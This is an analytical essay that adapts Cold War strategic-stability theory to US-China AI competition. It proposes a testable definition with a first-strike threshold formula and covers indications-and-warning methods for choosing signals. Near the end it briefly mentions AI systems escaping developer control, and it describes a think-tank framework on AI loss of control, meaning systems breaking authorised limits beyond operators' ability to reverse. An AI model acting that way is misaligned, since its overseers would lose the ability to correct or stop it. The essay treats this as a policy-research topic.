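# Strategic instability from advanced AI: how to define it and which signals reveal it

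## Strategic stability before AI

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking a rival first, racing it for an advantage, or attacking early to stop its rise. Strategic instability is a condition in which the reasons for doing these things grow. American strategists developed these ideas for nuclear strategy in the 1950s and early 1960s. Scholars and officials now apply them to artificial intelligence, especially to the rivalry between the United States and China.

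### First strike and second strike

A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to retaliate with devastating effect. Under mutual deterrence, two rivals both have this capability, so neither has anything to gain by attacking the other.

American planners took more than a decade to see how much deterrence depended on weapons that could survive a surprise attack. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that no victory would be worth the retaliation that followed it. The same year, William Borden published a book predicting a duel between air bases that surprise would decide. American policy in the early 1950s reflected Borden's fear, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), although in 1951 the United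 States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25. A lead that large gives little safety if a surprise attack can destroy the weapons. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel that advised President Eisenhower, concluded that the country could not count on its retaliatory force surviving an attack. The Air Force then kept some of its bombers in the air at all times and put solid-fuel missiles in hardened, scattered silos, while the Navy put others on submarines.

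On this argument, a state is also safer when its *rival's* forces can survive an attack. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building invulnerable forces too. He reasoned that Moscow could not contemplate an attack on the United States unless it felt vulnerable to one. The same logic made missile defences suspect, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, and so make striking first more tempting.

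### Crisis stability and race stability

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, is the best-known statement of these ideas. Its first chapter opens with the point that strategic weapons may give an enormous advantage to whichever side starts a war. Schelling had already described how this advantage could lead to war between two states that both prefer peace. One government fears an attack and considers striking first, since that is better than being struck. Its rival sees the preparations, draws the same conclusion and prepares too, which confirms the first government's fear.

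Schelling and Halperin set three aims for arms control, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019): to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. The first aim corresponds to what strategists now call crisis stability, the part of strategic stability that concerns the temptation to strike first during a confrontation. The second corresponds to race stability ("arms race stability" in the nuclear literature), which concerns the pressure to build up because the rival might. These labels came later. Gerson found that the early writers said only "stability" and nearly always meant crisis stability.

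James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the two are one phenomenon at different speeds. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) he lists what a government can do if it fears a nuclear attack in a crisis, in order of how long each step takes:

- Within seconds to days it can fire its weapons.
- Within hours or days it can raise their alert level, as China's defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969, when he feared an imminent Soviet strike.
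- Over months it can move existing weapons. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba came partly from learning, in early 1962, that Washington had studied a first-strike plan the summer before.
- Over years it can build new ones.

Acton calls a deterrent relationship stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to change its forces out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Beliefs matter because a government that wrongly thinks its missiles are vulnerable will behave much like one whose missiles are.

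This is a narrow definition, and many people mean something wider. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms talks with Russia, distinguished three uses of "strategic stability", which Acton reports:

1. Most narrowly, no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces.
2. More broadly, nuclear-armed states are not fighting one another.
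3. Most broadly, states live in a peaceful and harmonious regional or global order.

The United States mostly uses the narrow sense. Russian officials use both narrow and broad senses, sometimes counting NATO's conventional forces as a threat to stability. In much of the Chinese literature that Acton cites, stability requires balance and symmetry, so the classic concept does not apply directly to a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. Specialists still work with the narrow sense, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) uses it as the baseline for comparing national views. It is also the easiest to test, because the broader senses depend on the absence of war, which can have many causes, or on harmony, which is hard to observe. How far to extend the narrow sense for AI is a separate question.

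### The security dilemma, pre-emption and prevention

The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why states that want only safety end up in a race. Jervis (1978) gave the classic statement of it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb shows this pressure. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to tolerate a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. A government that accepts the advocates' view has to build the bomb, whatever its intentions, and its rival then faces the same choice with more reason for alarm.

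Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma varies. It is worst when attack is easier than defence and when a state that falls behind cannot recover, and it eases when states can safely wait and see. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. A race between the United States and China would then be the normal state of affairs, and its mere existence would be a weak warning sign. If Jervis is right, a new technology can make an ordinary rivalry worse, and an observer should be able to see it happening.

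Two kinds of fear can lead a state to attack early. A pre-emptive attack comes from the belief that the rival is about to strike. Acton notes that Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that the Americans also planned to pre-empt. A preventive attack comes from the belief that the rival will be much stronger later, even if it is not about to strike now. In November 1950 the CIA warned that Soviet leaders might deliberately provoke a war while their relative strength was at its peak, which the CIA expected in about 1952.

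Classical theory focused mainly on pre-emption, and Jervis (1991), in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, thought this left a serious gap. The standard formula compared the payoff of striking first with the payoff of striking second but left out how a government expects to fare if peace holds.

A little algebra shows what the omission costs. Let F be the value a government puts on a war that it starts, S the value of a war that its rival starts, and P the value of continued peace. If the government thinks the rival will attack with probability p, then waiting is worth pS + (1 − p)P. As long as peace is better than being struck, attacking looks preferable once

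p > (P − F) / (P − S).

With the invented values P = 0 for peace, F = −80 for striking first and S = −100 for being struck first, the government attacks only if it is more than 80% sure that a strike is coming. If the rival has a secure second-strike capability, starting the war is almost as ruinous as suffering it (F = −99), and the threshold rises to 99%. If F stays at −80 but the government expects a worse future without war (P = −60), the threshold falls to 50%. If P drops below −80, the government prefers war even when it is certain that the rival would never attack.

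A high p therefore drives pre-emptive attack, and a low P drives preventive attack. Survivable forces help against both because they lower F, but they do not raise P, which reflects how a government sees its own prospects. Much of the anxiety about a rival pulling ahead in AI is that P will fall.

### The stability-instability paradox

Stable nuclear deterrence can make smaller conflicts more likely. If neither side would ever start a nuclear war, neither can credibly threaten one in answer to a limited attack, so limited attacks become safer to make. Jervis credits this idea, the stability-instability paradox, to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. In the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union was acquiring a second-strike capability, Western leaders feared that it could use its larger conventional armies in Europe while its missiles deterred the United States from intervening.

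*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) found some statistical support for the argument in a new dataset of nuclear capabilities, where several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. The result probably deserves less confidence than its strength suggests, because there are few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals. Jervis had also objected to the argument's logic, because a leader who starts a small war cannot be sure that it will stay small. That uncertainty deters even when a deliberate nuclear response is not credible.

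How much the risk of nuclear escalation deters a conventional war seems to depend on where the war would be fought. *The Geography of a U.S.-China War* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) argues that nobody could have kept a war limited in Central Europe, with its dense cities and many military targets, and that both blocs knew it. A war over Taiwan would take place largely at sea and in the air around one island. Beijing and Washington might each believe they could contain it, which would make them more willing to start one. If that is right, a more secure Chinese nuclear force could improve crisis stability in the narrow sense while making a conventional war more likely.

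Some governments respond to the paradox by making nuclear use easier again. Researchers at NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's institute, note that such measures can undermine stability at the nuclear level, though few scholars have tried to establish how widely this holds.

A broader objection is that this account overstates the role of weapons. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or runaway escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. He sees July 1914 and Pearl Harbor, the strategists' favourite warnings, as products of political choices. He also points out that the superpowers reached an understanding over Berlin and West Germany in 1963, when the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority, and that their détente broke down in the 1970s, after the arms treaties had supposedly secured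 stability. Jervis, who was more sympathetic to the concept of strategic stability, found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off at once if they could.

Acton answers that defenders of stability claimed only that once relations are badly strained, for whatever reason, it is better that nobody feels pressed to strike first. They never claimed that weapons cause wars by themselves. This defence holds, but it implies that technical evidence of vulnerability means little without evidence about the political context.

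### The actors and the technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models.

The United States and China dominate the debate because they are the two leading AI powers, which Gavin calls today's technological superpowers, as well as nuclear-armed rivals and the likely opponents in a war over Taiwan. Russia matters less in AI but remains a major nuclear power. Acton wrote in 2013 that it was the only country that came close to being able to attempt a large disarming strike on the United States. Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have smaller arsenals. They matter partly because a small force may be easier to find and destroy, and partly because a crisis between two of them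 could draw in a larger power. The companies that build the most capable AI models also matter, and they have no close counterpart in the Cold War.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several large differences between the two technologies recur in these works. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology useful across the economy, so a state that expands its AI capacity may be preparing for war or just trying to get richer. For this reason, scholars mostly avoid calling the overall competition an arms race, though they accept that military uses of AI could produce one. Private industry leads AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons almost from the start. There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima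 to create a shared view of the danger.

The difficulty of counting AI systems is the difference from nuclear weapons that most weakens the classical method. Cold War analysts could estimate warheads, silo hardness and missile accuracy, then model a nuclear exchange to see whether either side did better by attacking first. Acton thinks those models left out too much, including misperception and bad advice, but the analysts at least had something to measure. AI is harder to measure because software isn't tied to a fixed site like a silo, copying it costs almost nothing, its capabilities change within months, and an outsider may not be able to tell a military system from a civilian one.

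Compute is the nearest thing to a countable input, and several of the works in Hatz's review compare advanced chips to uranium. Chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. Baker, one of the reviewed authors, argues that inspectors could make verifying an AI agreement no harder than the nuclear verification they have already managed, if they focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Developers also need them in bulk mainly to train a model and to run it at scale. Once a developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a thief copies them, others can have the capability without repeating the training, a problem that uranium controls never had to address.

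## How to define strategic instability from AI so that it can be tested

Researchers and officials who write about AI use "strategic stability" to mean several different things, and many never define it. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI is making relations between the United States and China less stable.

### How researchers use the term

The phrase "AI-induced strategic instability" is a catalogue label. PromptRiskDB's *AI-induced strategic instability*, an entry in an online database of AI risks, attaches it to a passage from Clarke and Whittlestone's *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022). Clarke and Whittlestone do not use the phrase themselves. Their passage lists ways in which AI could make conflict more likely by changing the choices that states face:

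- AI could make hidden nuclear launch sites easier to find and destroy.
- Cyberattacks that use AI could knock out a rival's nuclear command and control, the system through which a state orders or withholds nuclear weapons.
- AI could hide where an attack came from, which lowers the cost of starting one.
- States could act more aggressively if AI makes their military decisions harder to explain.
- Military AI that is powerful but easy to destroy could tempt its owner to use it before losing it.

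This list of causes is useful, but Clarke and Whittlestone never say what condition the causes produce. The passage omits racing between states, and the possibility that one group gains a decisive lead appears in a different part of the survey, on power and inequality. Every item is something that AI "could" or "may" do, so no observation would count against the list. The database's classification of the risk as unintentional and arising after deployment is also confusing, because a government that strikes first does so on purpose and may be acting out of fear of a system that nobody has deployed yet.

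Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to a US Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd (Mitre, 2025). The first four problems are wonder weapons, shifts in the balance of power, nonexperts who can build dangerous weapons, and AI systems that act independently. The fifth, instability, centres on a race for AGI among countries and companies, in which tensions rise and the pursuit of superiority leads to conflict instead of deterring it. Mitre thinks that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself.

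Mitre's categories overlap, however. One of his wonder weapons is a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot respond in kind. Such a weapon gives a direct reason to strike first, but someone who tracked only the fifth problem would miss it. The fifth problem is also about instability arising from the pursuit of AGI, so a targeting system already in service may not count. And Mitre doesn't say at what point competition becomes instability, so anyone who already considers the US-China competition a race can treat the problem as confirmed.

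RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, later commissioned a set of papers on the subject without asking contributors to share a definition of stability. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects them. Sarah Kreps argues there that the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be stabilising. Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right to some extent, because Kreps is mostly writing about miscalculation between states, while Brundage counts accidents and misuse as well as war.

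The most careful definition is in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* by the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026). He calls a situation stable if two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power, including both capabilities and intentions, so that nobody needs to start or escalate a war "unless it is deliberate". He means this to separate wars that governments choose from wars that fear or error pushes them into, but the distinction is unclear for preventive war. A government that bombs a rival's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead has acted deliberately, yet would say that its core interests left it no choice. Horowitz says that stable rivals feel no pressure for a preventive strike, but under his definition such a war could still be called consistent with stability because it is deliberate.

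The online essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* handles this case better. It describes "fundamental instability" as a situation with no peaceful equilibrium that everyone has an interest in keeping. Its examples include a world where second-strike capability has become infeasible and a world where one party will soon outmatch everyone else. This definition covers both pre-emptive and preventive attack, but it describes an end state, and an analyst also needs to know whether two countries are moving towards that state.

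### How governments use the term

China has used the language of strategic stability about AI in two different ways. The first is military. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 position paper on military AI in which China warned of strategic miscalculation, lost trust, escalating conflicts and damage to "global strategic balance and stability". This is close to the classical concern, although the warning mixes causes (miscalculation) with results (escalation). It also adds balance, which is a separate condition from stability because a state can be far behind its rival and still have no reason to attack it.

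The second usage dates from the summits of 2026, when the two governments agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, explained the phrase in May (Xinhua, 2026). According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), by September President Xi Jinping was giving it four elements: cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and promises of peace. China Policy's *Constructive strategic stability explained* describes the older usage as negative, meaning the prevention of war, pre-emptive strikes and arms races, while the new one requires positive content, including trade, public health, agriculture and tourism.

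Xinhua's *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026) also includes AI in this vision, calling for continued dialogue on AI, joint work against misuse and human control of the technology. But the vision also includes "moderate competition" and "manageable differences", for which no measure exists. A fall in farm trade would count against stability in this sense even if nobody's reasons to start a war had changed.

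Michael Clarke (2026) treats the phrase as a *tifa*, a set political formula that Chinese leaders use to define and build their agendas. A *tifa* is evidence of what Beijing wants the relationship to be about. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts fairly openly that the new wording will "dilute the narrative of competition".

American officials have mostly kept to the narrow nuclear sense, as in a 1990 joint statement with the Soviet Union that focused on removing incentives for a first strike. The White House nonetheless adopted the 2026 phrase and applied it to commerce, so Washington and Beijing agreed to the same words but meant different things by them. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Washington called two new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the May agreement.

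On AI itself, US officials have talked more about transparency. Before the September summit, they proposed a mechanism for mutual notification of AI-related security incidents. Lonergan reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a move "from opaque to more transparency". Transparency can prevent misjudgements, but it is a poor definition of stability because a government can become more open while its rival's reasons to attack grow, and it might even be revealing that it is about to win.

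### Four tests for a definition

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions across 69 terms, draws on the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's criteria for a good legal definition. Such a definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others have added that people should be able to tell in advance whether a case falls under it.

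The review also shows how definitions fail when they rely on a proxy. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to raise the figure six times in a decade as ordinary machines caught up. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without strictly putting them in orbit. If an analyst defined instability as, say, the deployment of AI that can track submarines, the definition would likewise go out of date, and it would miss every other way of threatening a nuclear force.

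For strategic instability four tests matter most.

1. **It names the actors.** "AI is destabilising the world" is impossible to check. "AI is giving Beijing a stronger reason to strike American forces first" is at least a claim about somebody.
2. **It describes a condition and not an event.** Unstable rivals can go for years without a war, by luck or good judgement, and stable ones can fight over something they both value. If war is the definition, the evidence also comes too late to be of use.
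3. **The condition can be absent.** There must be some state of affairs that an honest observer would call stable. A definition that counts all rivalry, or all uncertainty about AI, has no such state.
4. **It separates AI's contribution from ordinary hostility.** The United States and China would have reasons to fear each other over Taiwan if nobody had invented machine learning.

| Usage | Names the actors | A condition, not an event | Can be absent | Separates AI's part |
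|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Whittlestone | No, "powerful actors" in general | Partly; a list of causes | Unclear, no threshold | Yes |
| Mitre | Partly; nations and companies | Yes | Unclear, since a race may be enough | Yes, but only for AGI |
| Horowitz | Yes, two or more countries | Yes | Yes | No, it is a general definition |
| China's 2021 paper | No | Mixed | Unclear | Yes, for military AI |
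| The 2026 summit phrase | Yes | Yes | Only if someone defines "moderate" and "manageable" | No |

The fourth test is the hardest to meet, because hostility also affects how governments use AI. Horowitz argues that states with little confidence in their second-strike capability are the most likely to put AI to dangerous uses in their nuclear forces. If he is right, a government that automates its nuclear warning system may be acting on a fear it already had, as well as creating a new one. An analyst then has to separate the danger that AI adds from the danger that was already there.

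### A working definition

A definition that meets these tests can combine the classical idea with the fear of a rival's rise:

> Strategic instability from AI exists when the development, use or expected future of AI gives at least one government what it sees as a stronger reason to do one or more of the following against a particular rival: (1) strike first in a crisis; (2) race to build up forces or AI capability because the rival might; or (3) attack before the rival pulls ahead.

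"Stronger" means stronger than the reason would be in the same political dispute without that AI. This comparison is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it directly, but to make it an analyst has to explain how the AI strengthens the incentive. If the supposed cause is a targeting system, for example, the analyst can ask whether the system exists, whether the rival knows about it and whether the rival's forces were already vulnerable.

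The definition includes the words "as that government sees it" because governments act on beliefs. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. The attacker could never test the plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that even if a disarming strike were technically impossible, a government might still attack because it feared that its rival would soon be capable of one. Under the working definition, instability could therefore be growing even if Fearon is right about the technology.

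AI companies have no missiles, but a race between them counts as a cause of strategic instability if it changes what a government has reason to do.

The three parts should be assessed separately because one can improve while another worsens. If Kreps is right, a faster race would improve stability on the first part and worsen it on the second. A single "stability" score would hide this difference and make her argument look contradictory.

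### The threshold for striking first

The threshold for attacking makes the first part exact. With P, F and S again standing for the values a government puts on peace, on starting a war and on being struck first, and p for its estimate of the chance that the rival will strike, it does better by striking once

p > (P − F) / (P − S).

The right-hand side is the loss from starting a war divided by the loss from being struck first, with both losses measured relative to peace. With P = 0, F = −60 and S = −100 (again invented values), starting the war is 60% as bad as being struck first, so the threshold is 0.6.

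Suppose an AI system learns to find most of the rival's mobile missile launchers. Fewer would survive a first strike to retaliate, so F rises from −60 to −20 and the threshold drops to 0.2. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30% would have waited before, because waiting was worth −30 and striking −60. Now striking is worth −20, so the government attacks even though the rival has done nothing different.

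The rival's missiles are now easier to destroy, so being struck first is also worse for the rival. If its S falls from −100 to −200 while its F stays at −60, its threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.3. One side's AI has therefore made both sides more willing to strike first, and if each realises this about the other, each has reason to raise its estimate of p. AI could also change p without changing either side's weapons. For example, a faulty warning system could raise a government's estimate from 0.1 to 0.7, which is above the original threshold of 0.6.

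This suggests measuring the first part of the definition by the gap between the threshold and p. Instability has grown if AI narrows this gap for at least one side. With p at 0.1, better targeting narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.1. Nobody attacks, so a count of wars would show no change, but a scare that was harmless before would now be enough to start a war.

The model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions matter more for AI than they did for missiles:

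- There are only two choices, to strike or to wait. Real governments can also put forces on alert, move them or pick up the telephone. Waiting may bring better information too, which makes it worth more than the formula allows. If AI speeds up a crisis, that extra value shrinks.
- F is the same whether or not the rival was about to attack. In reality, a strike against forces already on alert would probably go worse.
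- The model treats p as a given. But a government that prepares to strike makes its rival more likely to strike.
- The state is a single calculating mind. Horowitz thinks that psychology and organisational behaviour will matter more than the technology in how people use military AI. An officer who trusts a machine too much is hard to fit into three payoffs, and an accidental launch involves no decision to strike at all.
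- Nobody can observe F, S or P. What one can sometimes judge is the direction in which a new capability moves them, and perhaps which of two capabilities moves them more.

So the numbers are useful for checking an argument but not for forecasting. Anyone who claims that an AI system makes a first strike more likely should be able to say which of the four quantities the system changes, for whom, and in which direction.

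### Racing and attacking early

A state is racing, in the sense of the second part, if it builds more or accepts more danger than it would if its rival verifiably slowed down. Spending alone cannot show this, because a country may buy chips simply to get richer.

Declarations don't settle whether countries are racing, either. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese five-year plan that urges the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Both are consistent with a race, but also with ordinary economic ambition, and politicians talked about semiconductors and electric cars in much the same way. Cutting corners on safety would be better evidence. If a government drops a safety check it previously thought necessary, and cites its rival's progress as the reason, it is accepting a danger it would otherwise have avoided.

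The third part concerns what a government expects from the future. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the premise that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. Disempowerment depends on the size of the gap in capabilities rather than on any fixed level of AI. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to be disempowered, even if an American company reaches each milestone first. In the formula, a growing gap lowers P for the state that is behind.

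The definition needs to specify what counts as an attack. Mueller points out that a state could try to stop a rival's AGI project by cyberattack, sabotage or assassination, and that many such attacks might stay covert. A definition limited to open military force would miss these, and they may be the most likely forms of preventive attack. It seems reasonable to count any deliberate act that destroys or disables a rival's AI capability, and to exclude spying and export controls. Both can be hostile and can be evidence of a race, but states have used them for centuries and they are not usually considered first strikes.

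### Borderline cases

A dispute over tariffs on soybeans or beef, however bitter, is not strategic instability under the working definition, though it might well be under the 2026 summit phrase. A dispute over advanced chips is harder to classify. If a cut-off only raises costs, it is not strategic instability under the working definition either. If it convinces a government that it will fall behind for good, it lowers P and strengthens the reason to race or to attack early. The test is the change in that government's expectations, and the amount of trade affected may be a poor guide to that change.

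One state can be far ahead of another without any instability, as long as the state that is behind expects to find the result tolerable. If the definition of stability required balance, the superpowers would count as unstable even in 1963, when they reached their understanding over Berlin, and so would nearly every pair of rivals in history.

However, a trailing state's acceptance of the lead can be fragile. Suppose the state values continued peace at only −50, with F = −60 and S = −100. It still prefers peace to starting a war, so it looks resigned in calm times. But its threshold is 10/50, or 0.2, compared with 0.6 if peace were still worth 0. A crisis could quickly undo its acceptance, so an analyst should ask *why* the state tolerates the lead. Its acceptance is much more reassuring if it is confident that the leader will leave it alone than if it only lacks a good moment to act.

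If an AI system brings down one country's power grid and everyone knows why, the result may be a catastrophe, but it gives no state a new reason to attack another. The same is true if an AI system escapes its developer's control, or if terrorists use AI to make a pathogen, which Fearon considers a more serious threat than war between great powers. These dangers need names that distinguish them from strategic instability. An accident becomes relevant to strategic instability if the victim suspects sabotage, or if it disables a warning system during a crisis. Incident notifications like those Bessent's officials proposed would help mainly in these two cases, where one government does not know what has happened and has to guess the other's intentions.

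### Objections to the concept

Critics have long suspected that "stability" is a polite word for the existing order. On this view, the state that leads in AI calls the situation stable and treats the state that wants to catch up as the problem. The working definition is partly open to this criticism because its third part treats the weaker state as the likely attacker. But the stronger state's rush for a decisive lead contributes as much to the weaker state's incentive to attack as the weaker state's fear does, so an assessment has to list both. The definition does not imply that stability is fair or that it outweighs everything else. People may reasonably want to change a stable but unjust relationship, though very few would want to do so through a nuclear war that began because each side thought the other was about to attack.

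A related worry is the stability-instability paradox, in which stable nuclear deterrence makes lower-level conflict more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that military AI has intensified the paradox by compressing the time for decisions and automating critical processes. If so, a finding that AI has left nuclear deterrence intact would be only partly good news, because it would not show whether a clash between drones in the Taiwan Strait had become more likely. An analyst who reported that finding as "AI is not destabilising" would mislead people.

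The other common complaint is that the term is vague. Horowitz concedes that strategic stability is "much clearer in the abstract than in the specific", and the 2026 summits showed that this vagueness can be useful to diplomats. The two governments might have agreed on nothing if they had insisted on a precise definition, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* welcomed the shared wording as a possible basis for more cooperation on nuclear weapons. An assessment does need a precise definition, but an analyst can stipulate one without asking diplomats to adopt it.

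A term can be useful even if people dispute its boundaries. LawAI makes this point about AGI, noting that countries still make environmental and energy policy although people disagree about what counts as "the environment" or "energy". A fairer test is whether two analysts with opposite views of China, given the same facts, would usually put them under the same part of the definition. The three-part version should do reasonably well on that test for the cases above. It does worse on questions of degree, because it gives no figure for how much stronger a reason must become before it deserves attention.

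The most serious objection is that evidence is lacking. Horowitz writes that researchers cannot yet assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically, because the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage. He is probably right about nuclear forces. The second and third parts of the definition depend less on that evidence, since governments can race, or fear a rival's lead, before any of them integrates AI into its nuclear forces. But both parts depend on motives and expectations, which governments often hide and sometimes misreport, so observers have to infer them from what governments do.

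## How to choose signals and judge what each is worth

Since the late 1940s, intelligence agencies have tried to work out from a rival's actions whether it is preparing to attack, a practice they call "indications and warning". Much of their method also applies to AI, where analysts can make the same mistakes.

### Indicators and indications

Cynthia Grabo, who was a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, writes that American agencies began in about 1948 to list the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war (Grabo 2002). Each step on such a list is an indicator, and information that the rival is taking that step is an indication. If "the army cancels leave" is on the list, a report that commanders cancelled leave last Tuesday is an indication. The absence of something expected can also be an indication.

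The distinction is meant to have analysts decide what matters before the news arrives, because someone who starts from the news can nearly always make it fit a theory.

Grabo names three sources for a list of indicators: logic and long precedent, knowledge of the rival's military doctrine, and the rival's behaviour in a recent war or crisis. She thought no amount of theory could replace the last. There is almost no such evidence for AI, because no known war or near-war has started over a rival's AI. A list of AI indicators therefore has to rest mostly on logic, which makes it less trustworthy.

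Grabo warns that a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on an indicator list, and that collectors will see only a fraction of those. Seeing few of the listed steps is therefore only weak reassurance. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article in the CIA's journal, gives the extreme case of a pre-emptive attack with missiles alone, which might need so little preparation that it would leave almost no indicators. A cyberattack on a rival's data centres could leave similarly few.

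Analysts can hope to notice when a rival's posture changes in a way that makes dangerous action more likely. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, argues that this was always the purpose of indications and warning, and that the method fell out of fashion because politicians and the public came to expect predictions of specific events. Noticing such changes is a more modest goal than predicting events, and it suits strategic instability well because the working definition describes a condition that can worsen without any attack.

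### Choosing a signal in five steps

A dropped safety check, which is possible evidence of racing, can serve as an example. The details here are invented.

1. Write out the route as a chain of steps. A government learns that a rival's AI models are catching up. Its officials decide that a mandatory safety test takes too long, and they waive it. Developers release stronger models sooner, and the rival's government waives its own test. If a link looks implausible once it is on paper, the route is weaker than it sounded.
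2. Ask what each step would leave in public view. The officials' worry might leave a speech, the waiver an amended rule, and the early release a thinner set of test results than last time. Some steps leave nothing. Grabo would keep them on the list anyway, because collectors sometimes get lucky.
3. Name the source and how often it is updated. An official register of rules is better than a newspaper's impression of the mood, and a source that appears once a year cannot warn of a crisis that lasts a month. Grabo also advises filing each item under the date when it happened, because the order of events matters more than the order in which the analyst heard of them.
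4. State in advance what reading would count as worse and what would count as better. A waiver that cites the rival's progress would be worse. An offer to restore the test if the rival keeps its own would be better. A waiver that mentions only the cost to business would be neither.
5. Estimate how well the signal discriminates, meaning how much more often it would appear if instability were growing than if it were not.

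During the Cold War, the National Indications Center, the American body responsible for warning of a Soviet attack, tried to quantify the last step. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner describe how five experienced judges scored each of 28 of the centre's 123 indicators against seven hypotheses, ranging from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A score of +2 meant the indicator strongly supported the hypothesis, and −2 meant it counted strongly against it.

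The judges agreed closely on many indicators. They disagreed on others partly because they understood the hypotheses differently, and much of that disagreement disappeared once they clarified the terms. Analysts who have not agreed on what "instability" means will have the same problem.

Ramsey and Boerner also use a simplified example in which one indicator scores +1.5 under two different hypotheses. The indicator supports both quite strongly, but because the scores are equal, it doesn't help in choosing between them. A large military AI budget could be an indicator of this kind, since it fits both a government that wants to strike first and one that wants only to deter.

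The 28 indicators included both "increased belligerency" in Soviet propaganda and a sudden shift to softer themes, possibly meant to lull the United States. Either could reasonably indicate a particular plan. But an analyst who treats both as alarming in general violates the fourth step, because then no change in Soviet propaganda could be reassuring.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's framework

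The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has adapted the indications and warning method to AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies it to AI systems that break their authorised limits in ways their operators can no longer prevent or reverse. That danger is separate from strategic instability under the working definition, but the method is still relevant.

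IST built the framework from four closed-door discussions between April and October 2025 with people from leading AI companies, safety and security research groups, universities and policy. Its staff also interviewed AI researchers and engineers and ran two tabletop exercises that simulated AI crises. The framework is organised expert judgement, with no past disasters to test it on. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control.

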